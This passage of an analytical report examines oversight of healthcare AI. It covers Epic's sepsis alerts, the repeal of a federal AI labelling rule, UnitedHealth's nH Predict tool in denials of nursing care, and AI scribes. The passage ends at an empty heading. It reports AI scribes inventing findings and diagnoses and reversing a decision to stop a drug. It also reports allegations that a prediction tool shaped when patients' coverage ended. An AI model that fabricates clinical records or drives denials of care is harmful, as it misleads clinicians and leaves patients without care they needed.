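The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 admitted patients develop sepsis, which is close to the rate at large academic hospitals. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag 17% of the other 930 patients, or 158 people. Of these 181 alerts, 87% would be false. The total fits MedCity News's report that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of patients.

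Some of the 23 correct alerts would be for patients whose doctors were about to act anyway. Wong told MedCity News that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice". False alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many alarms stop responding to them. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias. A nurse who has checked seven patients in a row and found no sepsis may reasonably give less attention to the eighth, who may have it.

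Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed largely about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Hospitals assign these codes after the event, generally without recording the hour the patient became ill. A test based on them can therefore count an alert as a success even if it came after doctors had begun treatment.

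The model's design made this problem worse, because its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so their suspicion could itself raise the score. Hospitals needed to know whether high scores came before anyone had noticed the sepsis. The accuracy range in Epic's fact sheet did not show this, even if it correctly measured whether high scores went with a sepsis diagnosis.

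Other hospitals' results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. In the county emergency departments, which were still using the model in 2023, Ostermayer and colleagues found that it caught 14.7% of cases, that 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and that the median warning time was zero minutes.

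### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis it is trained to predict, from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

Wong and colleagues tested this version at four US health systems, across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. The old model kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs of 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. Epic's figures for the new version, 83% to 86%, fall within the range the researchers found for it.

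For each site, the researchers picked the threshold at which the new model would catch 60% of cases. The rows below present the results in the same way as the previous example, but the first row comes from an earlier group of patients and a different choice of threshold.

| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 70 | 23 | 47 | 158 |
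| Version 2, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

The figures for the new version leave out some of the sickest arrivals. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without software, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would still be overestimating it.

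Even the better model produces many false alerts. To catch one case that will begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient and having a nurse check at the bedside before calling a doctor. These steps make the alerts more manageable but not more accurate.

The right threshold also varied greatly between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital's settings would be a poor guide for another. Local training probably contributes to this difference. It can improve the model, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different version, so a good result in Cleveland is weaker evidence that the model will work at a hospital in Texas.

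Any warning system already in use is also difficult to check because its alerts can affect the outcome being measured. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when clinicians take cultures and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which can help the patient count as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not appear in the figures. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

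By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The old model's failings had been public since 2021, and a replacement had been on sale for nearly three years, which complicates the claim that better records lead to better oversight. Some of these organisations may have tested the old version and found that it worked well enough, since it performed respectably in some places. Others may have lacked the staff or money to change. Hospitals could raise the threshold or turn the alerts off, and doctors could ignore them, but hospitals depended on Epic to change the weights in the old formula.

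These studies compared alerts with diagnoses and did not survey patients, so the effect on patients' trust is unknown. Most of the patients probably never knew that the model was scoring them.

### What Epic's documents left out

The gaps in the sepsis fact sheet were part of a wider pattern. A Stanford team compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's clinical models with 15 sets of published guidelines on what developers should report. The documentation met barely 40% of the guidelines' 220 recommendations, according to Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021).

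For nine in ten models, Epic's documents largely followed the dozen most common recommendations, which cover matters such as a model's purpose, training data and accuracy statistics. They were much weaker on the facts a hospital would need to predict how a model would perform on its own wards. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data. Most of the documents did not report tests for racial, ethnic or sex bias, and few reported whether performance changed over time. Almost none compared the benefit of early warnings with the harm of false alarms.

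The 40% figure is crude because it counts a minor formatting recommendation the same as a test for racial bias. A developer may also have run tests that it did not write up, but a hospital can't use results it hasn't seen when choosing a model. Jonathan Lu, who co-wrote the study, proposed a public dashboard showing which facts each developer had disclosed, so that hospitals could compare products and developers would have a reason to improve.

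### The federal label

The US government took up a similar idea in its HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024. The rule applied to developers of certified health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that the rule reaches more than 96% of hospitals.

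From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to show users 31 facts about the tool, which the rule calls source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, which included who built the tool, who paid for it, the patients it was for, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

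The label would have helped a careful buyer of the original sepsis model. A buyer who saw that Epic had tested the model against billing codes could have asked whether the alerts came before or after treatment. But Michigan could not have learned from any label that the AUC there would be 63%, because that depended on its patients and how its doctors worked. A hospital can use a label to help decide what to test, then compare the results with the label's claims.

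In December 2025 the federal office responsible for HTI-1 proposed dropping these duties in a new rule, HTI-5. The office, now called ONC again, ran the survey of predictive AI in hospitals under the name ASTP. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the 31 facts. It had also found no evidence that the label had led hospitals to remove bad algorithms or test algorithms locally. The office had forecast in HTI-1 that better sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing.

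This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The labels had been available for less than a year, and a hospital committee that read one had no reason to announce it. The office said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels, but it based this on a letter from the EHR Association, whose member companies had to produce the labels. It is also unclear why the labels should be judged by whether doctors and nurses use them. The people who decide whether to buy a model need to know how its developer validated it, but a doctor on a night shift does not.

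The office's argument about fairness between companies was better. HTI-1 covered developers of certified record software, while other technology firms could sell similar AI to hospitals without providing the same information. A hospital might have a full label for its sepsis alert and nothing comparable for a tool it had bought elsewhere. Extending the duty to every company would also have solved this problem, but the office said it lacked the legal power to do so.

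According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the label's real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 was milder overall than the proposal. However, the rule still eliminated the label, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, not the cost of the AI label alone.

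The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old duties remain in force until then. ONC argues that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal rule against discrimination. But many of the prediction tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule will be the only federal minimum for those tools. European law, by contrast, is moving towards more duties on developers.

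Hospitals can still ask for the 31 facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the list in their purchase contracts and again with every update of the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and is also less likely to have staff who could find the same information by testing the model.

### Checks inside the hospital

ASTP found that most US hospitals evaluate at least some of their predictive models. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Both can be true, because a hospital can test one model thoroughly and leave others untested, and "evaluate" could mean anything from a full study to a meeting about the developer's figures.

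A useful local test requires stored scores, an agreed definition of the illness, someone who can analyse the scores, and enough patients. Suppose a small hospital sees 200 cases of sepsis in a year and its model catches 60% of them. Chance alone could make that result about 7 percentage points too high or too low. That margin is wide, but still small enough to distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches 33%.

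Bias is harder to test, because the hospital has to divide its sepsis cases into smaller groups. Michigan's four months of data on the new sepsis model included 1,345 patients with sepsis, of whom 45 were Hispanic. With only 45 patients, an estimate of the share of cases the model catches could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model was disproportionately worse for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but they used data from four health systems. A single hospital that reports no evidence of bias may have too few patients to detect it.

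Testing before launch is also not enough, because patients, treatments and software change. A review of 12 studies of clinical AI projects found that nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. Yesil (2026), summarising the review in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

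That conclusion goes too far. Researchers who write up a new tool tend to describe how they built it and may not mention the committee that looks after it later. Twelve studies are also a small and probably unusual sample of the AI that hospitals use. The finding is still worrying, because these teams cared enough to publish. If they had arranged for nurses to report bad alerts and for someone to act on the reports, one might expect at least a few to have said so. The review's remedy is a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance, and there are proposals in Britain for continuous monitoring.

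Most hospitals that want better oversight have to decide for themselves what it should include. An AI committee can require a local test before a tool goes live, name a person to monitor it afterwards, and set a performance level below which the hospital will switch it off. The last step is easy to neglect. Wong and colleagues could not compare two sepsis models fairly by running both silently, because the hospitals already depended on them for patient care. Before a warning system fails, a hospital that relies on it needs a plan for working without it.

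Outside accreditors may help to set common standards. URAC, a US accreditation organisation, now has a programme for healthcare AI, and *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes it from the viewpoint of an organisation that went through it. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has worked with CHAI on guidance for the responsible use of AI. An accreditor can check whether a hospital has a committee, a list of its models and a procedure for reporting faults. These checks would be worthwhile, but a hospital could pass all three and still run a poor sepsis model if its committee never looked at the alerts. Accreditation would be a stronger check if inspectors picked one model and asked to see its latest local results.

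Accreditation may not increase patients' trust much. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the type of safety auditing made no measurable difference to trust, and an accreditation certificate is at least as remote from a patient's own care as an audit.

*Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools* (Yesil, 2026) describes how Stanford Health Care's Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI includes patients in the review of new tools before the hospital starts using them. The patients' concerns differ from those of the data scientists. They worry that an automated summary will leave out something personal that mattered to them, or that a doctor will look at the screen instead of at them.

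A patient panel would probably not have discovered that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, because finding that out took a statistical analysis of thousands of records. But it could have asked what happens to patients whom the model flags by mistake, such as whether they have extra blood tests or are given antibiotics they don't need, which can't be learned from an accuracy figure. Such panels are slow and expensive, however, and software updates arrive faster than a panel can meet. If Stanford's patients review a tool only before launch, they will also miss the faults that appear later, unless the hospital shows them the monitoring results.

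## An insurer's algorithm and patients' appeals against denied care

An insurer can save money by ending a patient's care too early. The best-documented dispute over this concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. naviHealth, the company behind the tool, manages these stays for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

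The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve more than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays each plan a set amount per member, so the plan keeps more money if the member uses less care. Medicare covers a nursing facility stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. A prediction made at admission can't show whether a patient meets that test, because the answer depends on how the patient is recovering.

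Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, brought the tool to public attention in 2023. Their series began with a tip from a nursing home employee, according to the Goldsmith Awards' summary, *Denied by AI*. naviHealth told them that it used the tool as a guide to the help a patient might need, not to decide coverage. naviHealth had published no studies of how well the tool worked in practice, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken*, and the court has yet to rule on how the company used the tool.

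### From prediction to denial

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients of similar age, diagnosis and health, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. It then estimates what care the patient will need and for how long. The result is a written outcome report. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, describes one for a patient who entered a facility in June 2019, with a projected stay of 16.6 days. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that patients rarely if ever saw these reports, and that staff refused requests for them because the information was proprietary.

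A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then follows the patient's stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of this job. Coordinators collect records from the facility and can approve more days but can't refuse them. If they are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a doctor. They also use nH Predict to help choose when to review each patient, although the company says the final schedule rests on their clinical judgement.

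Even by the company's account, the AI tool helps determine when a patient's coverage comes into question. A patient predicted to recover quickly may have their coverage questioned sooner. The tool therefore influences the eventual decision, even if the doctor who makes it never sees the outcome report.

The patient with the 16.6-day projection received a denial on day 17, according to the patient's attorney. This timing fits both sides' accounts. A doctor may have deferred to the prediction, or a coordinator may have scheduled a review around the predicted date, in which a doctor found that the patient no longer qualified. This is also only one case, and patients who left later than predicted would have had no reason to contact a lawyer.

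The reporting on staff targets is harder to reconcile with the company's description. According to Kelly, in *News Briefs*, STAT found that naviHealth pressed employees to keep stays to the algorithm's targets or face discipline. According to the complaint, the target was to stay within 1% of the projected days. That would allow a margin of four hours for a single 16.6-day stay, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. Coordinators would still be under pressure, because they would have to offset each long stay with a short one. UnitedHealth replies that the targets are irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care.

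Only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors and 2,000 coordinators. The company says it has given the plaintiffs' lawyers the names of the medical directors who reviewed their claims, so it can evidently trace who decided a case. But Glennette Kell, a plaintiff recovering from emergency leg surgery, alleges that she asked for the doctor's name after each denial and the company refused to give it.

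The complaint also alleges that the company ended coverage for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, without reviewing his physical therapist's notes. An audit log of which documents the doctor opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of a review than the doctor's name on the file, which doesn't prove that anyone read the notes. It would also help to know whether the doctor could see the predicted discharge date, because automation bias might then have unintentionally affected the decision.

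Finally, the nursing facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, a form whose content Medicare regulates. In Lokken's case, the company explained that "more inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary" and that there was a recommended plan for a safe discharge. A family could not have learned from this explanation that software had estimated the length of his stay. Patients receive the detailed reasons, in a document called the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if they appeal. European law, by contrast, gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-influenced decisions.

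They also had little time. Kell learned on 14 September 2023 that her coverage would end on the 16th.

### What an appeal can correct

A patient whose coverage is ending can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. A patient who loses can ask the same organisation to reconsider. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council, and reaching the council can take years.

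The insurer issued Kell a second denial on 26 September, the day before she won her appeal against the first. Another denial followed in October. She lost both her appeal against it and a reconsideration, and paid about $10,000 to stay in the facility. Carol Clemens, who could not walk unaided and could speak only a few words, lost her appeal within a day or so. She went home in early January 2024, fell three days later and was soon back in hospital with a brain bleed. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and they do not prove that a longer stay would have prevented the fall.

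The lost appeals are a problem for the plaintiffs, because independent reviewers upheld several of these denials. The denials may have been correct under Medicare's rules, even if the results were harsh. Or the reviewers, working quickly, may have missed things the patients' doctors could see. The complaint offers some evidence of such a mistake in Kell's case, since the same organisation reached opposite conclusions within two weeks while her leg was still immobilised. Her recovery over those two weeks could also explain the change.

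In either case, the reviewers had to decide whether the patient still qualified for care. They did not have to find out why the insurer had denied it, so an appeal can correct a wrong denial without revealing that software contributed to it. According to the complaint, reviewers can restore one patient's benefits but can't order an insurer to change how it uses an algorithm. Appeals would provide stronger oversight if a regulator collected the results, compared them with the algorithm's predictions and acted on any pattern.

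A patient who wins an appeal can still lose confidence in the process. When Kell had another operation that November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. According to the complaint, she went home without trying because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse to pay. Because no claim was denied, her case would not appear in any count of denials or appeals.

### The 90% figure

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, found the claim still circulating as breaking news in September 2026. It comes from the introduction to the complaint, where the plaintiffs state that UnitedHealth knows its model has this error rate. Their detailed allegation, many pages later, is instead that over 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or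 by administrative law judges. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove.

Even if the figure is right, it describes only denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 and win 90. If every reversal corrects a mistake, at least 90 denials were wrong. The 900 denials that patients didn't appeal could all have been right, for an error rate of 9%, or all wrong, for an error rate of 99%. The appeals help narrow this range only if the people who appeal are typical of those who don't.

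Appealed denials probably aren't representative of all denials. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, especially if they live alone, and the denials they accept may be among the worst. Reversals can also happen for reasons other than a mistake. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives up when a case reaches a judge. If so, some denials were reversed because the company chose not to defend them, which doesn't show that they were wrong.

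The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which have different members and a different appeals process from Medicare Advantage. At that rate, the 1,000 denials in the example above would lead to two appeals, far too few to support any claim about the other 998 denials.

A reversal rate also does not measure the software's accuracy. To test nH Predict, a researcher would have to compare its predictions with how long patients needed care, including all those whose stays UnitedHealth never cut short. Comparing the predictions with how long patients stayed would be misleading, because ending coverage on the predicted date makes the prediction look accurate. The sepsis alerts had a similar problem, since they could prompt the treatment that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

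Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate of how many were wrong. Federal inspectors who examined denials from 2019 found that private insurers repeatedly went beyond Medicare's rules, according to Ross and Herman's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. But the article adds that the algorithms' precise role in such decisions remained unclear.

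### What the Senate investigators found

The Senate subcommittee had more information than the patients did, having obtained over 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, and two other insurers. Its main figures concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before care begins whether to pay for it. They do not include stays that an insurer cut short, which are the main subject of the lawsuit.

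UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of prior authorisation requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the share rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The rise was steepest after naviHealth took over managing these requests, while UnitedHealthcare was also automating parts of the process. The subcommittee did not establish how much of the increase came from software, but called the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion had caused them.

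A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court memorandum, the company says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any aspect of prior authorisation since May 2023. This suggests that they used it for some part of that process before then, although it is consistent with the company's claim that the tool never decided a case.

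The investigators also found minutes about a different model, which sorted requests into those that UnitedHealthcare could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In early tests, reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, denials increased because reviewers were finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed. This could be true, but the company had a financial reason to accept that explanation, and the minutes do not show whether an outside doctor would have agreed with the extra denials.

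In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw bad denials before they did any harm. It could also use them to refuse care to people who were unlikely to appeal, which would make the appeals system almost useless as a check. The company's memorandum calls this tool "proposed", and the Senate report does not show that anyone used it for either purpose.

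### The records the court ordered disclosed

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that using an algorithm instead broke that promise. An insurer could weaken future claims of this kind by rewording its documents, but it would then have to tell members about the software.

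The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) settled much of the dispute over which internal records UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs.

| Subject | Must disclose | May withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, who developed it, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
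| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Records on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and the savings it projected | General data on company value, revenue and profits |
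| Patients' cases | Names of staff involved in denial notices for 300 patients | Names of staff in the remaining cases |

UnitedHealth must also produce records of government investigations into its use of AI for these claims. The court allowed requests going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth's plans started using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can see what changed.

Losing the source code may not hurt the plaintiffs much, because they need to know how people used the predictions, and the staff records bear on that more directly. If the patient files contain both the predicted discharge date and the denial date, the plaintiffs could also count the days between them. Gaps clustered around zero would show that the prediction affected the timing of denials. They would not prove that doctors deferred to the prediction, because coordinators already use the tool to plan reviews. To prove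 deference, the plaintiffs would need evidence from the doctors' own work, such as cases in which a doctor denied care although the medical notes clearly supported a longer stay.

Under the order, the records go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, not the public. Other patients will learn what is in them only if the records appear in an open filing or at trial. In May, the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to comply.

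By August the two sides were arguing over damages for premiums that the plaintiffs say were too high for the service they received. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the request came more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They had not yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which would let them represent other patients.

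Litigation has been slow for people who were old and ill when it began. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists the estates of five of the eight original plaintiffs or patients among the parties. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) records UnitedHealth's argument that patients had to complete the appeals process before suing. If courts generally accepted that argument, many patients would die before a judge could examine the insurer's system.

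### Whether new rules would have changed the case

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. In a memo that February, it told insurers they could use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but could not end coverage on the prediction alone. These requirements prohibit what the plaintiffs say happened. But UnitedHealth says its doctors already assess every patient individually, so the rule would have made a difference only if someone could prove that they don't.

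Clemens's second stay came after the rule took effect. On 13 February 2024, a week after the memo, UnitedHealth told her that it would stop paying on the 16th, and she lost her appeal the next day. Her case shows that a patient could receive the same kind of notice and lose the same kind of appeal without learning whether the company had followed the rule, though it does not show that the company broke it.

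In 2026, the health department's inspector general found that barriers to care after a hospital stay had persisted and sometimes worsened in Medicare Advantage, according to LeadingAge's *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, had pressed for the investigation. Its summary covers prior authorisation decisions in general, which can become stricter with or without AI.

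California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also requires insurers to let state regulators inspect the AI tools they use in these reviews. Several of the *Lokken* plaintiffs lived in California, but the law would probably not have helped them even if it had been in force, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. For other kinds of insurance, the right to inspect may be more useful than the physician requirement, since UnitedHealth, for one, already says that a physician makes every denial.

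Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in its traditional programme. The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected services such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Technology companies screen the requests and receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, but clinicians must make any decision to refuse. A company can therefore earn more if Medicare pays for less care, an incentive similar to the one in the nH Predict case. Lower spending would be poor evidence that the pilot works, because wrongful refusals also save money. WISeR would not have changed the nH Predict case, because it covers neither Medicare Advantage nor nursing facility stays.

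The Senate subcommittee has proposed that Medicare collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump, which might have exposed the change at UnitedHealthcare much earlier. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold. Regulators received only the overall figure. With the detailed figures, they could have asked for a sample of patients' files without waiting for a nursing home employee to contact a reporter.

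## Notes and messages drafted by AI for clinicians to sign

A patient who appeals against an insurer's refusal relies heavily on the notes doctors and therapists wrote during treatment. AI now drafts many such notes. An AI scribe, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Similar tools draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's website or app. A clinician is supposed to read each draft, correct it, and sign or send it.

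AI scribes draft the records that other people later rely on. An investigator can check a radiology report against the X-ray, or a sepsis alert against the blood results, but usually has nothing to check the note of a conversation against. If the note is wrong, anyone who uses it to judge the doctor's decision will have the wrong facts. A doctor who acts on the note months later is also influenced by AI, often without knowing it.

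### From speech to signed note

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes the main steps in drafting a note. A smartphone or other microphone records the consultation. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and some products label each speaker. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often using a template. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record, suggest clinical codes or draft referral letters. The clinician edits and approves the result before it enters the record.

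Mistakes can enter at each step. Speech recognition may transcribe a drug name incorrectly, especially if someone talks quickly, has a strong regional accent or has a speech disorder. If a patient's daughter comes to the appointment and mentions her own symptoms, the software may attribute them to the patient. The language model has to leave some things out, and it may omit an important remark. It may also record a hypothetical statement as a diagnosis, or add something nobody said, an error called hallucination.

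A scribe also misses whatever nobody says aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, some of the doctors' speech served both the patient and the scribe. For example, a doctor pressing on a patient's abdomen might say aloud that it feels soft so that the scribe can record it, even though the patient doesn't need to hear it.

### "Continue tacrolimus"

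At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Yazdany, a rheumatologist who leads AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described one such mistake in the talk *AI and the Clinical Note*. A patient taking tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, had serious side effects. The decision at her appointment was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus."

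It is unclear from Yazdany's slides whether anyone corrected the note before signing it. If nobody did, the pharmacy might still stop supplying the drug, because cancelling a prescription is usually a separate step from writing a note. But a family doctor who read the note could assume the prescription had lapsed by accident and renew it. An emergency doctor could blame new symptoms on a drug the patient no longer took, and miss the real cause.

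In *AI in Clinical Practice*, another talk at the workshop, Lee warned that AI tools summarizing the chart later will treat an error in the earlier notes as confirmed history. The chart would then contain two entries that seemed to support each other, although both came from the same mistake. The workshop was about disability claims, which officials often decide from the charts of people they have never met.

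Some errors are much easier to catch. Platt, a health researcher at the same event, showed an AI-written note in which a patient reported no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a motorcycle, a surfboard, a cruise ship and a maglev train. But "Continue tacrolimus" looks like thousands of correct entries, so a reader can spot the error only by remembering the conversation, hearing the recording or finding a contradiction elsewhere in the chart.

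Patients who read their own notes can also catch errors. *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (Vainder, 2026) describes a woman who requested her records before seeing a specialist and found a diagnosis of breast cancer, which she had never had. Her doctor had used an AI scribe and had not noticed the entry. The story is second-hand, and Vainder does not trace exactly how the diagnosis got into the note. Patients are also much more likely to notice a cancer they never had than a wrong dose or a missing symptom.

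### How often scribes get it wrong

Reliable error rates from real consultations are scarce. Lee cites a study in which all six scribes made errors, but this doesn't show how many they made or how much the errors mattered. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied real visits by analysing comments that UCSF doctors submitted through a scribe's app over 16 months.

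The doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits and left written comments on 467 of them. Dai and colleagues set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety. Of the other 390, 72 concerned medication, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses, and 37 concerned mistakes about identity, such as attributing a statement to the wrong person. Doctors also complained that the scribe left out parts of important discussions, including the risks and benefits of surgery.

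This is about one medication complaint per 700 visits. It would be the true rate of medication errors only if doctors noticed and reported every mistake, which they clearly did not. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left a comment, while one left 151. The figures leave out wrong doses that doctors corrected without commenting and those they failed to notice. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

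Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In a separate survey, some UCSF doctors said that scribes prevented the slips that come from typing while listening. Others reported notes with invented examination findings and wrong vaccination records. Researchers would have to compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits to find out whether scribes make charts more or less accurate overall.

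AI scribes can also change the length and content of notes, as well as their accuracy. Yazdany reports that the average UCSF progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. In her examples, the scribe's notes record more of what the patient said but less of the doctor's thinking. In a plan she wrote herself, she explained why a swelling worried her, which drug she wanted to reduce first, and what to do if the symptoms came back. The scribe's plan for a later visit was a list of instructions. She now writes the plan without the scribe, because writing is how she thinks a case through.

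Two plans from one doctor can't establish a general trend, but losing the reasoning would matter for oversight, because a list of instructions shows a reviewer what the doctor decided but not why. Chen, Leung and Bajra argue in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* that a note should above all preserve the clinician's reasoning, for the clinician and for colleagues. They worry that trainees who use scribes too early may never learn to reason in writing.

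### What the randomised trials found

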